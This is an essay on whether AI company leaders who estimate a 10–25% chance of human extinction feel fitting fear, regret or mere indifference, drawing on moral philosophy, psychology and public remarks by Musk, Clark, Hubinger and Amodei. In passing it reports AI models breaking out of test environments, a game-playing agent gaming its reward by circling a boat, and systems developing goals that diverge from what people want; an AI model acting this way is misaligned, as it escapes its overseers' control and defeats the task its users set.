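Some of the philosophers who commented on Scheffler's lectures thought he had overstated this. Harry Frankfurt doubted that so much of what we value depends on there being later generations. Music and friendship might well still matter to people who knew there would be none. But even part of Scheffler's claim is enough to show that Musk's wish to be alive to see it lacks any sense of losing everything that other people would have gone on to do.

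Scheffler's disasters are certain, though, while the leaders put the chance of extinction at 10% or 25%. A cancer researcher who would give up her research in an infertile world has no reason to do so at 10%, because her work will probably still help patients. Despair doesn't fit those odds, and a person who thinks extinction is 10% likely can go on making plans, and enjoy them, without showing that he cares nothing for the future.

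### A duty to be afraid

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people who don't fear enough for later generations have a duty to cultivate that fear. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology can harm people so far in the future that our ordinary feelings don't extend to them. We fear for ourselves unprompted, but Jonas thought we must bring ourselves to fear for them "by an effort of reason and imagination". He was thinking mainly of slow environmental ruin, which he considered a greater threat than nuclear war, and his book influenced the German Greens.

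Ferguson thinks a duty to feel something makes sense even though people can't feel things on demand, because the duty covers what they imagine, which they can partly control. For example, a driver approaching a junction where she once nearly crashed can recall the near miss and drive more carefully. Ferguson finds support in Aristotle, who defined fear as a pain or disturbance that comes from imagining a future evil, and who observed that fear makes people deliberate. Aristotle also advised those who care about their constitution to make distant dangers seem close, so that citizens stay on guard, whereas Jonas wanted citizens to do this for themselves.

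On this view, an even temperament doesn't excuse an executive, because he could still spend an afternoon working out what his 20% estimate would mean for the people in his own town. Ferguson complains that Jonas never says who should be afraid or how much, and he doubts that small children should be. He suggests that the burden might depend on a person's power and contribution to the danger, in which case the heads of AI companies would bear more of it than most people.

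AI leaders might not like the caution that Jonas wanted fear to produce. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his rule that the existence of humanity must never become "a stake in the hazards of action". Anyone who says his own industry's work has a 10% chance of causing extinction is describing such a stake. A leader who agrees with Jonas about fear but keeps building AI has to explain why he rejects the rule.

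Sabine Roeser, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, gives a different reason to take fear seriously. She argues that emotions can help us notice moral features of a risk that a calculation of expected deaths leaves out. People may be angry about a chemical plant even when its accident rate is low because nobody asked them, or because they bear the danger while others take the profit. Consent and fairness are real considerations, and the anger helped people notice them, even if a risk analyst may put it down to ignorance of statistics. Much of the public reaction in September 2026 was similar. People objected that someone else was gambling with their lives, and that objection holds whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 15%.

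The traditional case against fear is that it distorts judgement. Aristotle compared people with strong feelings to a servant who rushes off before hearing the whole order, and to dogs that bark at a knock before they know whether it's a friend. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that frightened people focus on how terrible an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. Roeser herself accepts that fear can paralyse. Fear is also politically dangerous. Jonas came to think that democracy might be poorly suited to the crisis he feared, and critics accused him of entertaining the idea of dictatorship.

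Sunstein's objection is stronger against fear of a one-in-a-million risk than against fear of a one-in-ten risk, where a person can neglect the exact probability and still be right to be alarmed. Fear may also have helped to cause the AI race, which is a more awkward problem for Jonas. If Coxon is right about why people at Anthropic carry on, they are hurrying because they fear AI in careless hands. Fear alerted them to a possible disaster, but it was no guide to whether joining the race would make one less likely. Jonas allowed for this when he called fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for what is good and denied that it was the last.

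### Fear that one expects to feel later

Some builders may be calm because the systems that would frighten them don't exist yet. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) argues that this calm often rests on a mistake about probability. He starts from the rule that, if beliefs are treated as credences, your credence today should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you are to have each. If you expect on average to be more worried next year, you already have reason to be more worried now.

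His main example uses GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose you are 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your credence now should be

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.42.

But GPT-6 is far off and your gut doesn't believe in it, so when you imagine the scary version you write down 20% where you should have written 50%. That gives

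0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.18.

You then tell people 18%, and when the model arrives you are shocked that your estimate has risen to 50%, even though you expected everything that happened.

The rule also limits how much future alarm a person can consistently expect. Someone whose estimate is 10% can't think it more than one-third likely that he will ever reach 30%. If he thought it half likely, for example, his expected future estimate would be at least 15%, which is higher than his current one. In general, the chance that a credence will ever reach x times its current value can't be more than 1/x.

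Carlsmith thinks he broke the rule himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such AI exists, so he should have expected to feel 92% sure that things would be fine when faced with machines more capable than any human. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

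An increase in worry can be legitimate even if you expected it. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. This is consistent with your original estimate because there is also a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your risk will drop to zero. A jump from 8% to 50% would need further explanation.

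The same test works for a company leader. Suppose he says 10% in an interview. He also thinks there is a 60% chance that within three years his company will build a model that can replace its best researchers. When he pictures that day honestly, he expects to put the risk at 25%, and at 5% if the day doesn't come. His figure should already be

0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.17.

If he feels only the fear that suits 10%, he is leaving some of it for later.

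Carlsmith's rule is a theorem about probabilities, and there is no such theorem about emotions, so extending it to fear needs care. Part of the leader's fear on that day will come from the danger being close and demanding action within hours, and he has no reason to feel that part now. Only the part that comes from seeing how large the danger is applies in advance. The leader also shouldn't always defer to his future self. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows he will think a crash much more likely once he is on the plane, and who should ignore that when judging the risk now. Carlsmith generally trusts his own later self about AI, since that self will have seen more, but he adds that he must also trust it if he looks at a powerful system and finds it less frightening than he expected.

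People in the AI companies became more open about their fear in September 2026, after models broke out of test environments that summer. Anyone surprised by those incidents had good reason to become more worried. But safety researchers had predicted such behaviour for years. As Grace puts it, "Abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world," so a leader who had believed the researchers should have been worried already, even if the danger still seemed abstract.

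Carlsmith ends by asking how people will look back on this period if the danger turns out to be real. He thinks they will have feelings about what they did and about subtler things, such as their sincerity and "the tone we took on twitter". He warns readers against working themselves into a permanent state of emergency. But a person about to joke about extinction can fairly easily ask himself whether he expects to be ashamed of it.

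### Regret for one's own part

Fear would be a fitting response to one's own estimate for a bystander as well as for someone building AI. The builder also has to consider his own contribution to the danger, and two well-known discussions in moral philosophy suggest what he might feel about it.

In his essay "Moral Luck", Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any spectator, even one beside him in the cab, because he was the one who did it. People will rightly try to console him by saying he wasn't to blame, but Williams thought we would have some doubt about a driver who accepted this too readily. He called the driver's feeling agent-regret, and it can be fitting even when guilt isn't.

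In a 1973 article on what he called the problem of dirty hands, Michael Walzer describes a politician who deliberately does something terrible. Terrorists have hidden bombs around a city, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people the bombs would kill. Walzer thinks the politician may be right to give the order and should still feel guilty afterwards. The guilt is a moral remainder, left over even though he made the best choice he had. If he felt nothing, he would be a worse man and probably a more dangerous politician.

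Some utilitarians reply that if the order was for the best, the politician did nothing wrong and his guilt is a mistake, though perhaps a useful one. Walzer disagreed, because the politician still wronged the man who was tortured.

Both accounts concern harm that has already happened, whereas AI has not caused human extinction. If it does, nobody will be left to feel regret. A builder can therefore feel something about his part in extinction only beforehand, when it may never happen.

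Ordinary driving shows why regret doesn't extend to every risk. Every lorry driver puts pedestrians in slight danger on every trip, and it would be absurd for him to feel remorse each evening for the children he didn't hit. But suppose a driver believes that his brakes have a one-in-ten chance of failing on the hill above a village. He is carrying medicine that another town urgently needs, there is no other lorry, and he decides to go. The brakes hold. We would expect him to be shaken at the bottom, to tell the villagers what he did, and to repair the brakes before he drives that way again. If he drove off humming and took the lorry out again unrepaired the next morning, we'd doubt that he had understood the danger he put them in, even if the first trip was justified.

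Agent-regret therefore seems to extend to risk when the risk is large and the people exposed to it haven't agreed to it. The regret is then about the exposure rather than a death, and the exposure has already happened whatever follows. Philosophers disagree about whether exposing people to danger wrongs them if they come to no harm. If it doesn't, the driver owes the villagers less and should perhaps mainly feel relief, though he'd still have reason to dread the next trip.

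Walzer's politician is closer to the AI case than Williams's innocent driver because the builders know about the danger and say they have a good reason for creating it. They usually argue that less careful rivals would build it anyway, and Williams has a similar example. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, it will go to someone far keener. He might do some good by accepting, but the weapons he worked on would still be his work, and it would be strange if he felt nothing about them just because someone worse could have taken the job.

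Only someone who is right to carry on can have a moral remainder. If building AI at these odds is unjustified, the builders are simply guilty, and it would flatter them to say they have dirty hands. Remorse is also easy to display. Walzer worried that we have no way to punish politicians for what they do, and he admired the assassins in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who accept that they must die for their killing. An executive who suffers in public but faces no punishment may earn sympathy that makes it easier for him to continue.

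In the posts the press quoted in September 2026, staff at the AI companies mostly expressed fear. Fear fits a high p(doom), but it is a response to a danger the speaker shares with everyone else. A remainder would be a feeling about what the speaker himself is doing. Its absence from the quoted posts might explain why some readers found even the frightened ones unsatisfying.

### Clark's "appropriate fear"

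Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who was on stage with Amodei when Amodei gave his 25% estimate, made the most deliberate attempt of any AI builder to say what he feels. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley and published in October 2025, begins with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark says that with AI, we turn on the light and find a real creature. He adds that many people would like to believe it is only clothes, and that some are spending a great deal of money to persuade them.

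Clark is saying that our fear would be fitting, unlike a child's fear of a chair. He calls himself "deeply afraid" because, he says, AI systems develop more complicated goals as they become more capable, and these don't always match what people want. The systems have also begun to help build their successors, and he can't rule out that a later one will have its own ideas about how to build the next. He adds that Anthropic's latest model at the time sometimes seemed aware that it was a tool.

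He illustrates the trouble with goals by recalling a video game boat that he and Amodei wrote about in 2016, when both were at OpenAI. An AI system had learned to steer the boat in circles, hitting walls and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. When Amodei discovered this, he said "I love this boat," because it explained the safety problem. His pleasure at finding such a clear example is compatible with fear of what it showed, though out of context he would sound as if he were enjoying a sign of disaster.

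Clark also describes years of calling Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say, "I am worried that you continue to be right." If the account is accurate, his worry has lasted and has interrupted other things, which on Mason's view are signs of a sizable emotion. Clark told his audience that they had said little about their feelings that weekend and should admit to being anxious as well as excited.

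The speech is less convincing on what his fear leads him to do. He wants AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, among others, and he asks the public to force the companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. These requests would apply to Anthropic too, so they aren't empty. But he doesn't suggest slowing down. He says spending on AI training infrastructure across the frontier companies will rise from tens of billions of dollars that year to hundreds of billions the next, and presents the spending as a bet on his own prediction. For someone facing what he calls a creature that we don't fully understand, a demand for more disclosure is a mild response, though we can't say exactly how mild because he gives no probability.

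By the end of the speech, Clark has gone from "deeply afraid" to "a little frightened", alongside joy and optimism. These feelings are compatible, since people do have mixed feelings and he had said earlier that he was optimistic about making AI work for us. He also says that he feels "a lot of responsibility" for his own role and his company's. This is the closest the speech comes to a moral remainder, though he doesn't say that the company has wronged or endangered anyone.

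Zvi Mowshowitz called Clark's speech sincere and excellent in *AI #138 Part 2*, an issue of his newsletter. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get the regulation it wanted. A leader who sounds calm about extinction may look callous, but Clark found that admitting to fear can look manipulative.

Clark was more detached when the journalist Derek Thompson asked him why private companies should build AI if, as Anthropic has suggested several times, it resembles a nuclear weapon. He replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons, and that the main question is how society should govern such factories. That may be a reasonable account of a technology with many uses, but it would still be fitting to fear a factory that made nuclear weapons, and its owner would still need to justify running it.

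## When does calm become indifference?

Jack Clark called himself deeply afraid without giving a probability. Other people in AI have given probabilities of 10% or 20% and seem fairly comfortable. Critics suspect them of not believing the number, or of not caring about the people who would die. But someone who believes it and cares may still feel little, because human feelings don't grow in proportion to large numbers, and they fade with repetition.

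### Meaning the number and feeling little

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta how much they would pay to put nets over open oil ponds, where migrating birds were landing and dying. Some shoppers read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so people would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. This is the best-known example of scope insensitivity, a tendency to value a benefit or a harm about the same whatever its size.

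Exxon paid for the study after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when the company stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of their population, so a shopper who went by the percentages had little reason to offer more for the larger numbers of birds. Richard Carson, another economist, reviewed similar surveys and found that in most of them people offered more for larger benefits, though often not nearly in proportion.

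Even this milder effect could explain why the prospect of eight billion deaths feels no worse than that of eight thousand. It doesn't explain feeling nothing, since the shoppers offered about $80 even for the smallest number of birds. An executive who finds extinction about as upsetting as a bad plane crash is probably showing ordinary scope insensitivity, but that alone wouldn't explain why he found it less upsetting than the crash.

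The psychologist Paul Slovic studies the same problem with human victims. He calls it psychic numbing, a term he took from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed Hiroshima survivors. In a 1997 experiment, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and two colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 lives when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The participants were in effect willing to pay about $1,100 per life in the smaller case and $100 in the larger one.

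A frontier company could easily make this mistake. Suppose that two more weeks of testing would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.99%. That comes to

0.0001 × 8,200,000,000 = 820,000 expected lives,

which looks like a rounding error beside the 820 million expected deaths that remain.

Slovic also suspected that statistics deaden sympathy. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. But Maximilian Maier and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated the study with about a thousand people (2023), so the original result is not good evidence that people who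 discuss extinction in percentages stop feeling anything about it.

None of these participants was responsible for the danger, and most of them probably thought about it for only a few minutes. People at AI companies have had years to notice that their feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of lives at risk. Numbness may excuse them for feeling little, but when they decide how much testing to pay for, they can still multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people it would kill.

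In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (roughly "The Obsolescence of Human Beings", 1956), Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb, described a "Promethean gap" between what we can make and what we can imagine. He thought a person might manage to fear his own death, but that sharing the fear of ten other people was already too much, and that at the thought of the apocalypse the soul goes on strike. He later contrasted our position with that of utopians, who can't produce what they imagine.

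This seems only partly true of AI. Many of its builders had read and argued about the end of the world for years before they could build anything dangerous. Anders would probably have replied that they had imagined it as a story or a puzzle, never as something that would happen to their neighbours. But he was diagnosing a whole civilisation, so we can't use his diagnosis to judge whether a particular executive has the same problem. He also didn't treat the gap as an excuse. Like Jonas, he thought people had a duty to stretch their imaginations until they could feel what they were doing.

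Carol Cohn noticed something similar happening to herself when she attended a two-week summer course taught by nuclear strategists in 1984 and then spent a year among them at a university centre for defence studies. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes how the strategists called dead civilians "collateral damage" and the destruction of cities a "countervalue" attack. Their language described nuclear war from the position of the people who launch the weapons and had no good words for the experience of being bombed.

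Cohn had expected the nuclear strategists to be cold-blooded, but found them charming and decent ("Reader, I liked them"). She learned to speak as they did and enjoyed it. The words were quick and light, and using them made her feel in control. As she became more fluent, nuclear war frightened her less. When she tried going back to ordinary English, the strategists treated her as ignorant or naive.

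"P(doom)" could easily numb people who use it every day. Cohn's account is useful because she opposed what the strategists were doing, cared a great deal about the victims, and went numb anyway. But she was one observer at one institution, and nobody has done comparable fieldwork on extinction talk inside the AI companies. The posts of September 2026 also differ from the jargon she heard. Hubinger wrote "kill all humans", about the plainest phrase available, and many readers found that more shocking than jargon.

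### Caution, equanimity and detached concern

Several old traditions treat calm as something to work for. The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome thought that fear rests on a mistake about what is bad. In their view, a wise person instead has caution (*eulabeia*), a reasoned avoidance of what one should avoid. They counted it as one of three good feelings, along with joy and a rational kind of wishing.

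Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoicism around the year 100, said we should be confident about what isn't up to us, including our own deaths, and cautious about what is, namely our judgments and choices. He complained that most people are instead terrified of dying and careless about how they act. He compared them to deer that run from the hunters' feathers into the nets.

Strict Stoics held that only acting badly is truly bad, so death isn't, whether one's own or someone else's. Epictetus advised parents kissing a child to remind themselves that the child is mortal. Many readers find this callous. But an AI executive can't take much comfort even from this view, because wrongly exposing other people to danger is acting badly, and whether to approve a training run is up to him. A Stoic who was calm about dying in an AI catastrophe would still have to be extremely cautious about helping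 to cause it.

Buddhist writers worried more about states that can be mistaken for virtues. In the fifth century, Buddhaghosa, a monk working in Sri Lanka, compiled the *Visuddhimagga*, a manual of doctrine and meditation. Its chapter *The Divine Abidings* gives a far enemy and a near enemy for each of four virtues: loving-kindness, compassion, gladness at other people's good fortune, and equanimity. The far enemy is the virtue's opposite, as cruelty is the opposite of compassion. The near enemy resembles the virtue closely enough for people to confuse the two. The near enemy of equanimity is an "equanimity of unknowing", the calm of a person who is "unperceiving of danger". He resembles the wise person because neither is upset, but he is calm because he hasn't understood his situation.

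Buddhaghosa says a meditator can develop equanimity only after loving-kindness, compassion and gladness. It comes last partly because it suits a time when "there is nothing to be done" and the meditator has become an onlooker. He compares it to a mother with four sons who worries about the small one and the sick one but leaves alone the grown son who is busy with his own affairs. The head of a company building dangerous AI isn't an onlooker, because there is still much he can do about the danger.

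Buddhaghosa criticizes grief too. He calls it the near enemy of compassion and says that compassion has failed when it produces sorrow. The modern monk Nyanaponika agrees, writing in *The Four Sublime States* that a wise man's compassion stays "serene and calm" because otherwise he couldn't help. He wants this calm to be based on "vigilant presence of mind, not on indifferent dullness". A critic who demands visible anguish from AI leaders is therefore asking for something this tradition regards as a failing.

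Buddhaghosa grounds equanimity in the thought that beings own their deeds, so their happiness depends on their own choices. That thought may help a monk who can't relieve every misfortune, but this part of the Buddhist view doesn't transfer well to someone who creates a danger. If he could think the same about its victims, it would excuse almost anything. But the doctrine also makes him the owner of what he does, and Nyanaponika says that once we have acted, the deed stays with us for good.

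Medicine has the most practical version of the ideal. In 1889 William Osler told new doctors that keen feelings were a virtue, but that for everyday work he preferred "a callousness which thinks only of the good to be effected". He also warned them not to harden their hearts. Sociologists later named the professional attitude "detached concern", which is usually defended on the grounds that a surgeon can't operate while weeping.

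The psychiatrist and bioethicist Jodi Halpern criticizes emotional detachment in doctors in *From Detached Concern to Empathy* (2001). Her central case is a woman with diabetes who had undergone an amputation and whose husband had just left her. She refused the dialysis she needed to live, her doctors accepted this as a rational choice, and she died. Halpern thinks the doctors were wrong. In her despair, the woman believed she had no future, and the doctors picked up her hopelessness without noticing because they thought they had put emotion aside. If they had let themselves be moved and curious, they might have asked whether she would still feel that way in a month.

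Something similar could happen at an AI company. The claim that "the race can't be stopped" may be true, or it may express resignation that people have picked up from one another and stopped examining because everyone says it so calmly. Halpern's case doesn't show which, but it is evidence against assuming that the least emotional person in the room has the clearest view.

Osler's surgeon also usually had the patient's consent, whereas an AI executive doesn't have the consent of the people at risk. The surgeon's calm during an operation doesn't show how carefully he considered whether to operate.

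### Staying sane while expecting disaster

Some of the most detailed defences of composure come from people who think AI will probably kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published an essay called "Detach the grim-o-meter" under the name So8res about ten years before the book. He wrote that many people seem to have an internal gauge of how grim the world is and feel obliged to keep it accurate. He thinks this can't work, because the gauge has perhaps a dozen settings, while the world has billions of people in it and its whole future at stake. An accurate gauge would stay at the maximum for life. If people recalibrated it to ordinary ups and downs, their moods would swing with distant events that had nothing to do with their day.

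Soares recommends that people be grim when the work in front of them needs it, and otherwise let themselves be playful or relaxed. This is a sensible response to scope insensitivity, because if feelings can't track the size of a danger, it is better to use arithmetic. But Soares assumes that his reader badly wants the world to be different and is working on it. Without that assumption, his advice would suit someone who didn't care at all.

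The book's other author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, and journalists sometimes ask him how he copes with the end of the world. Yudkowsky (2025) gives three answers in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, though he doubts that many people can copy them. He refuses to play the stock character who goes mad as doom approaches, or to make the end of the world a story about himself. He also simply decides to stay sane. For him, this includes not rehearsing a future breakdown, since he thinks people often fall apart because they expect to.

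In October 1945 Robert Oppenheimer told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands, and Truman was furious. Eliezer Yudkowsky sympathises with Truman, because he thinks Oppenheimer was focusing on his own remorse instead of on nuclear weapons. Günther Anders took nearly the opposite view. He exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, who had flown the plane that checked the weather over Hiroshima and was later tormented by guilt. Anders thought Eatherly's torment was saner than other people's peace of mind.

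Yudkowsky has a point about where attention should go, since an executive who talks at length about his private agony is no longer talking about the people he may kill. But Yudkowsky doesn't recommend forgetting one's part in the danger. As a teenager he tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI. He now calls that a mistake, and says he worked out what he had done wrong and changed how he made decisions. AI builders who cite him to defend their own composure would need to be willing to do the same.

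Yudkowsky and Soares also differ from the builders in that they expect a disaster other people are creating, and they have spent years arguing against it. If their calm were a mistake, it would mostly mean that they had made less effort than they might have.

### Two people below a dam

Gina lives in a town below a dam, and she believes the dam has a 10% chance of bursting this winter. She has written to the council and can't afford to move. After some bad nights, she makes her peace with the danger and goes back to her garden. Her next-door neighbor Hugo believes the same thing and has also made his peace with it. He runs the dam, and he keeps the reservoir full so the company can sell more electricity.

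Gina and Hugo might describe the danger in the same words, and Hugo might be the gentler and more thoughtful neighbour. But Gina has accepted a risk to herself that she can't do much about, while Hugo has accepted a risk to the whole town that he could reduce by opening a valve. He can accept drowning only for himself, and the other residents haven't agreed to it. His calm may even put them in more danger if it gives him less reason to lower the water.

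AI leaders may think they are more like Gina. Suppose Hugo's company would replace him with someone who kept the water just as high. Then most of the danger is outside his control, and he can reasonably be calm about that part. If closing a frontier company would cut the risk of extinction only from 10% to 9.9%, its head might regard the 9.9% much as he regards an asteroid. The other 0.1 percentage points, or 8.2 million expected deaths, would still be up to him. So would many decisions short of closing the company, including how long to test a model and what to tell the public. Epictetus would have told him to be cautious about what he controls.

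It is also suspicious when everyone who adds to a danger considers it inevitable. Stanciuc calls the AI companies' position a "trap", in which nobody believes they can stop alone because that would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Each company may be right about this. But if three dam operators on the same river each assume they can't influence the other two, they will all be calm about a flood they could prevent by talking to one another. Similarly, a company head may be unable to change the outcome alone even though the companies could change it together, and a company head has some power to bring them together.

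A better objection is that people who handle danger need steady nerves. We want bomb disposal officers to be calm, and an alignment researcher who spends the day in dread will probably do worse research. This justifies calm while doing the work, but not calm about whether to do the work at all or whether the latest results are a reason to stop. The town should be grateful if Hugo stays calm while he repairs a crack, but it has reason to complain if he never seriously asks himself why the reservoir is full.

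### Telling them apart

Buddhaghosa's warning about near enemies means that we can't tell from a calm face or voice alone whether a speaker is indifferent. We might be able to tell from signs that a calm and caring person would show and an indifferent one probably wouldn't.

One test is whether the speaker understands the danger he is calm about. He should be able to describe it in some detail, including what it would mean for other people, and say what he doesn't know about it. Failing this test is more informative than passing it, which is fairly easy, since a well-briefed executive could recite all of this and feel nothing.

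What he has accepted also matters. He can accept that he may die of this and still care greatly about everyone else. But accepting that his company may cause it is incompatible with that concern unless he can explain why taking the risk is better for the people exposed to it.

We can also judge a leader's calm by what does upset him. Buddhaghosa regarded greed and resentment as equanimity's far enemies, so he thought it impossible to look on with equanimity while "inflamed with greed" or resentful. Someone with real steadiness should therefore stay calm about losing market share, a hostile article, or a rival's success. A leader who is serene about extinction but furious about a competitor's product launch isn't a calm person, but someone who minds the launch more. Outsiders can often observe how a leader reacts to such setbacks, and the reaction is quite hard to fake for long.

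The last sign is whether bad news still changes a leader's decisions. If feelings can't track the size of the danger, something else has to, such as a rule that the company won't release a model until it has passed certain tests. An equanimous leader who hears that the risk has doubled can keep his voice level and still postpone the release, while an indifferent one would keep to the schedule. Halpern's doctors would have failed this test despite their good intentions, so it can also identify people who care but have stopped listening.

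### Musk's remark

While presenting Grok 4, Musk said he had reconciled himself to a bad outcome and would like to be alive to see it. He had just called the model "the smartest AI in the world", according to Fortune (2025), and had himself raised the question of whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Béchard, 2025) reports that he also described making an AI smarter than humans as frightening. He had noticed the danger, so his calm was not quite that of someone unaware of it.

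Musk does badly on what he had accepted. The outcome would be bad for humanity, and the only consolation he offered was that he would get to watch. If Gina said something like this about the dam, we would take it as gallows humour. But Musk was in Hugo's position, presenting a product that his own company had built to compete at the frontier. He also could not claim to think the risk was negligible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, reported that he had given those odds of AI going bad the previous October, while he was raising billions of dollars for xAI.

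Musk doesn't look even-tempered about his rivals either. Fortune describes the launch as part of a heated race with Altman, after the two fell out bitterly. That is a reporter's description, and Musk has said he fears what OpenAI might do with the technology, so some of his hostility could come from concern about safety.

The evidence on how Musk responds to bad news is mixed. His company, xAI, had just had a clear warning when its previous model praised Hitler and made other antisemitic comments. xAI blamed unauthorised manipulation and said it was taking corrective measures. It then released Grok 4 without a system card, the report on safety testing that companies normally publish with a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI published one the following month. The delay doesn't prove that xAI skipped safety testing, since a company can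 test a model carefully and be slow to write up the results. But a leader who had accepted the danger and still cared about it would have had strong reason to publish the results on time.

This is a reasonable case that Musk's remark expressed indifference to other people's share of the risk, at least when he made it. The case that Musk himself is indifferent is weaker, because he spent years warning about AI when that brought him little obvious benefit. His resigned attitude might also be numbness, or despair at having failed to stop something. Finding out which would require looking at what he has done at xAI when safety and speed conflicted, and very little of that is public.

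### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger didn't claim to be calm, so it is odd to test his reply for equanimity. The exclamation mark made him sound cheerful to many readers, but nothing else in the post suggests he had made peace with anything. He was specific about the danger, and an indifferent person would have had little reason to volunteer that Anthropic had no plan yet. That admission was embarrassing for his employer and for him, since finding the plan is his team's job.

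He doesn't seem to have put the company's reputation ahead of the danger either. paddo argues that he and other staff turned Coxon's resignation into a "disclosure" by confirming what Coxon had said. But it is only one post, and speaking frankly about a danger is much easier than giving something up to reduce it.

The weakest part of the reply is his statement that Anthropic "is trying its best". People can try their best at something they shouldn't be doing, and Hugo might truthfully say the same about maintaining the dam. Stanciuc thinks Hubinger had decided that the argument about competitors was a good enough reason to keep working. That is a fair guess, but Hubinger didn't make the argument in the post. He also didn't say what he thought Anthropic should do if it became able to build superintelligence and still had no plan, which would be much better evidence about him than his punctuation.

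The public can't tell whether bad news affects his views or, through him, the company's decisions. They don't know whether he has ever advised Anthropic to delay a model, whether its leaders listened, or whether he has the power to insist. His job gives him an unusually good chance to reduce the danger, and it is hard to call a researcher indifferent when he spends his working life on alignment. The job also makes him useful to a company that is helping to create the danger. The post would read the same whether its author had accepted that position after a great deal of painful thought or drifted into it with very little.

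Calm is also hard to judge from public remarks. If Coxon is right that executives are privately afraid, their public composure is partly a performance, and these tests would be measuring how well they handle interviews. Outsiders can't check which of the calm executives are frightened, or whether fear has changed any of their decisions.

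## How should someone who holds such an estimate speak of it?

If Jacob Coxon is right, some AI executives keep their fear private because they want to sound sensible. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 20% could keep the estimate private too, warn people without giving a number, give the number alone, or give the number and explain what it means, what he bases it on and what he is doing about it. We can compare these four policies by what each would give the people at risk.

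### Four notices from the dam

Hugo, from the earlier example, runs the dam, thinks it has a 10% chance of bursting this winter, and keeps the reservoir full to sell more electricity. Suppose this time the residents know nothing about the danger, and Hugo is deciding what to post in the town square.

| Policy | Hugo's notice | What a resident could do |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | None | Carry on as before |
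| Warning without a number | "The dam poses a serious risk." | Worry, and ask how serious |
| Bare number | "There's a 10% chance that the dam will burst." | Think about moving, without knowing when the flood might come or how far it would reach |
| Number with an explanation | "I think there's about a 10% chance that the dam bursts this winter and floods everything below the church. I'm judging from a crack that we can't fully inspect. Lowering the water would remove most of the danger, but we'd sell less electricity." | Move, get a second opinion on the crack, or demand that Hugo lower the water |

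If Hugo says nothing, the residents worry less, and his silence would be reasonable if he put the risk at one in a billion. At 10%, it leaves the decision to Hugo, the only person in town whose company profits from the danger. The fourth notice is the most useful to the residents and the most embarrassing for Hugo because they learn from it what he could do and hasn't done, which may be why people in his position so rarely write one.

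AI leaders are rarely silent, but they can be vague. Nate Soares's *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a September 2026 interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic, and the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A year earlier he had put it at 25%. Viewers could not tell whether he had become more optimistic or thought that 25% was not all that high.

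Coxon's thread was a much franker warning, also without a percentage. It reached an enormous audience, so a warning doesn't need a number to get attention. But in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had named no project that could be shut down and given no examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. She thought he was more likely to create anxiety than change. She is a little hard on him, since he did say that a remedy might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, but her main complaint is fair. When a friend who covers the arts asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse, Coxon's posts gave Forlini little to pass on.

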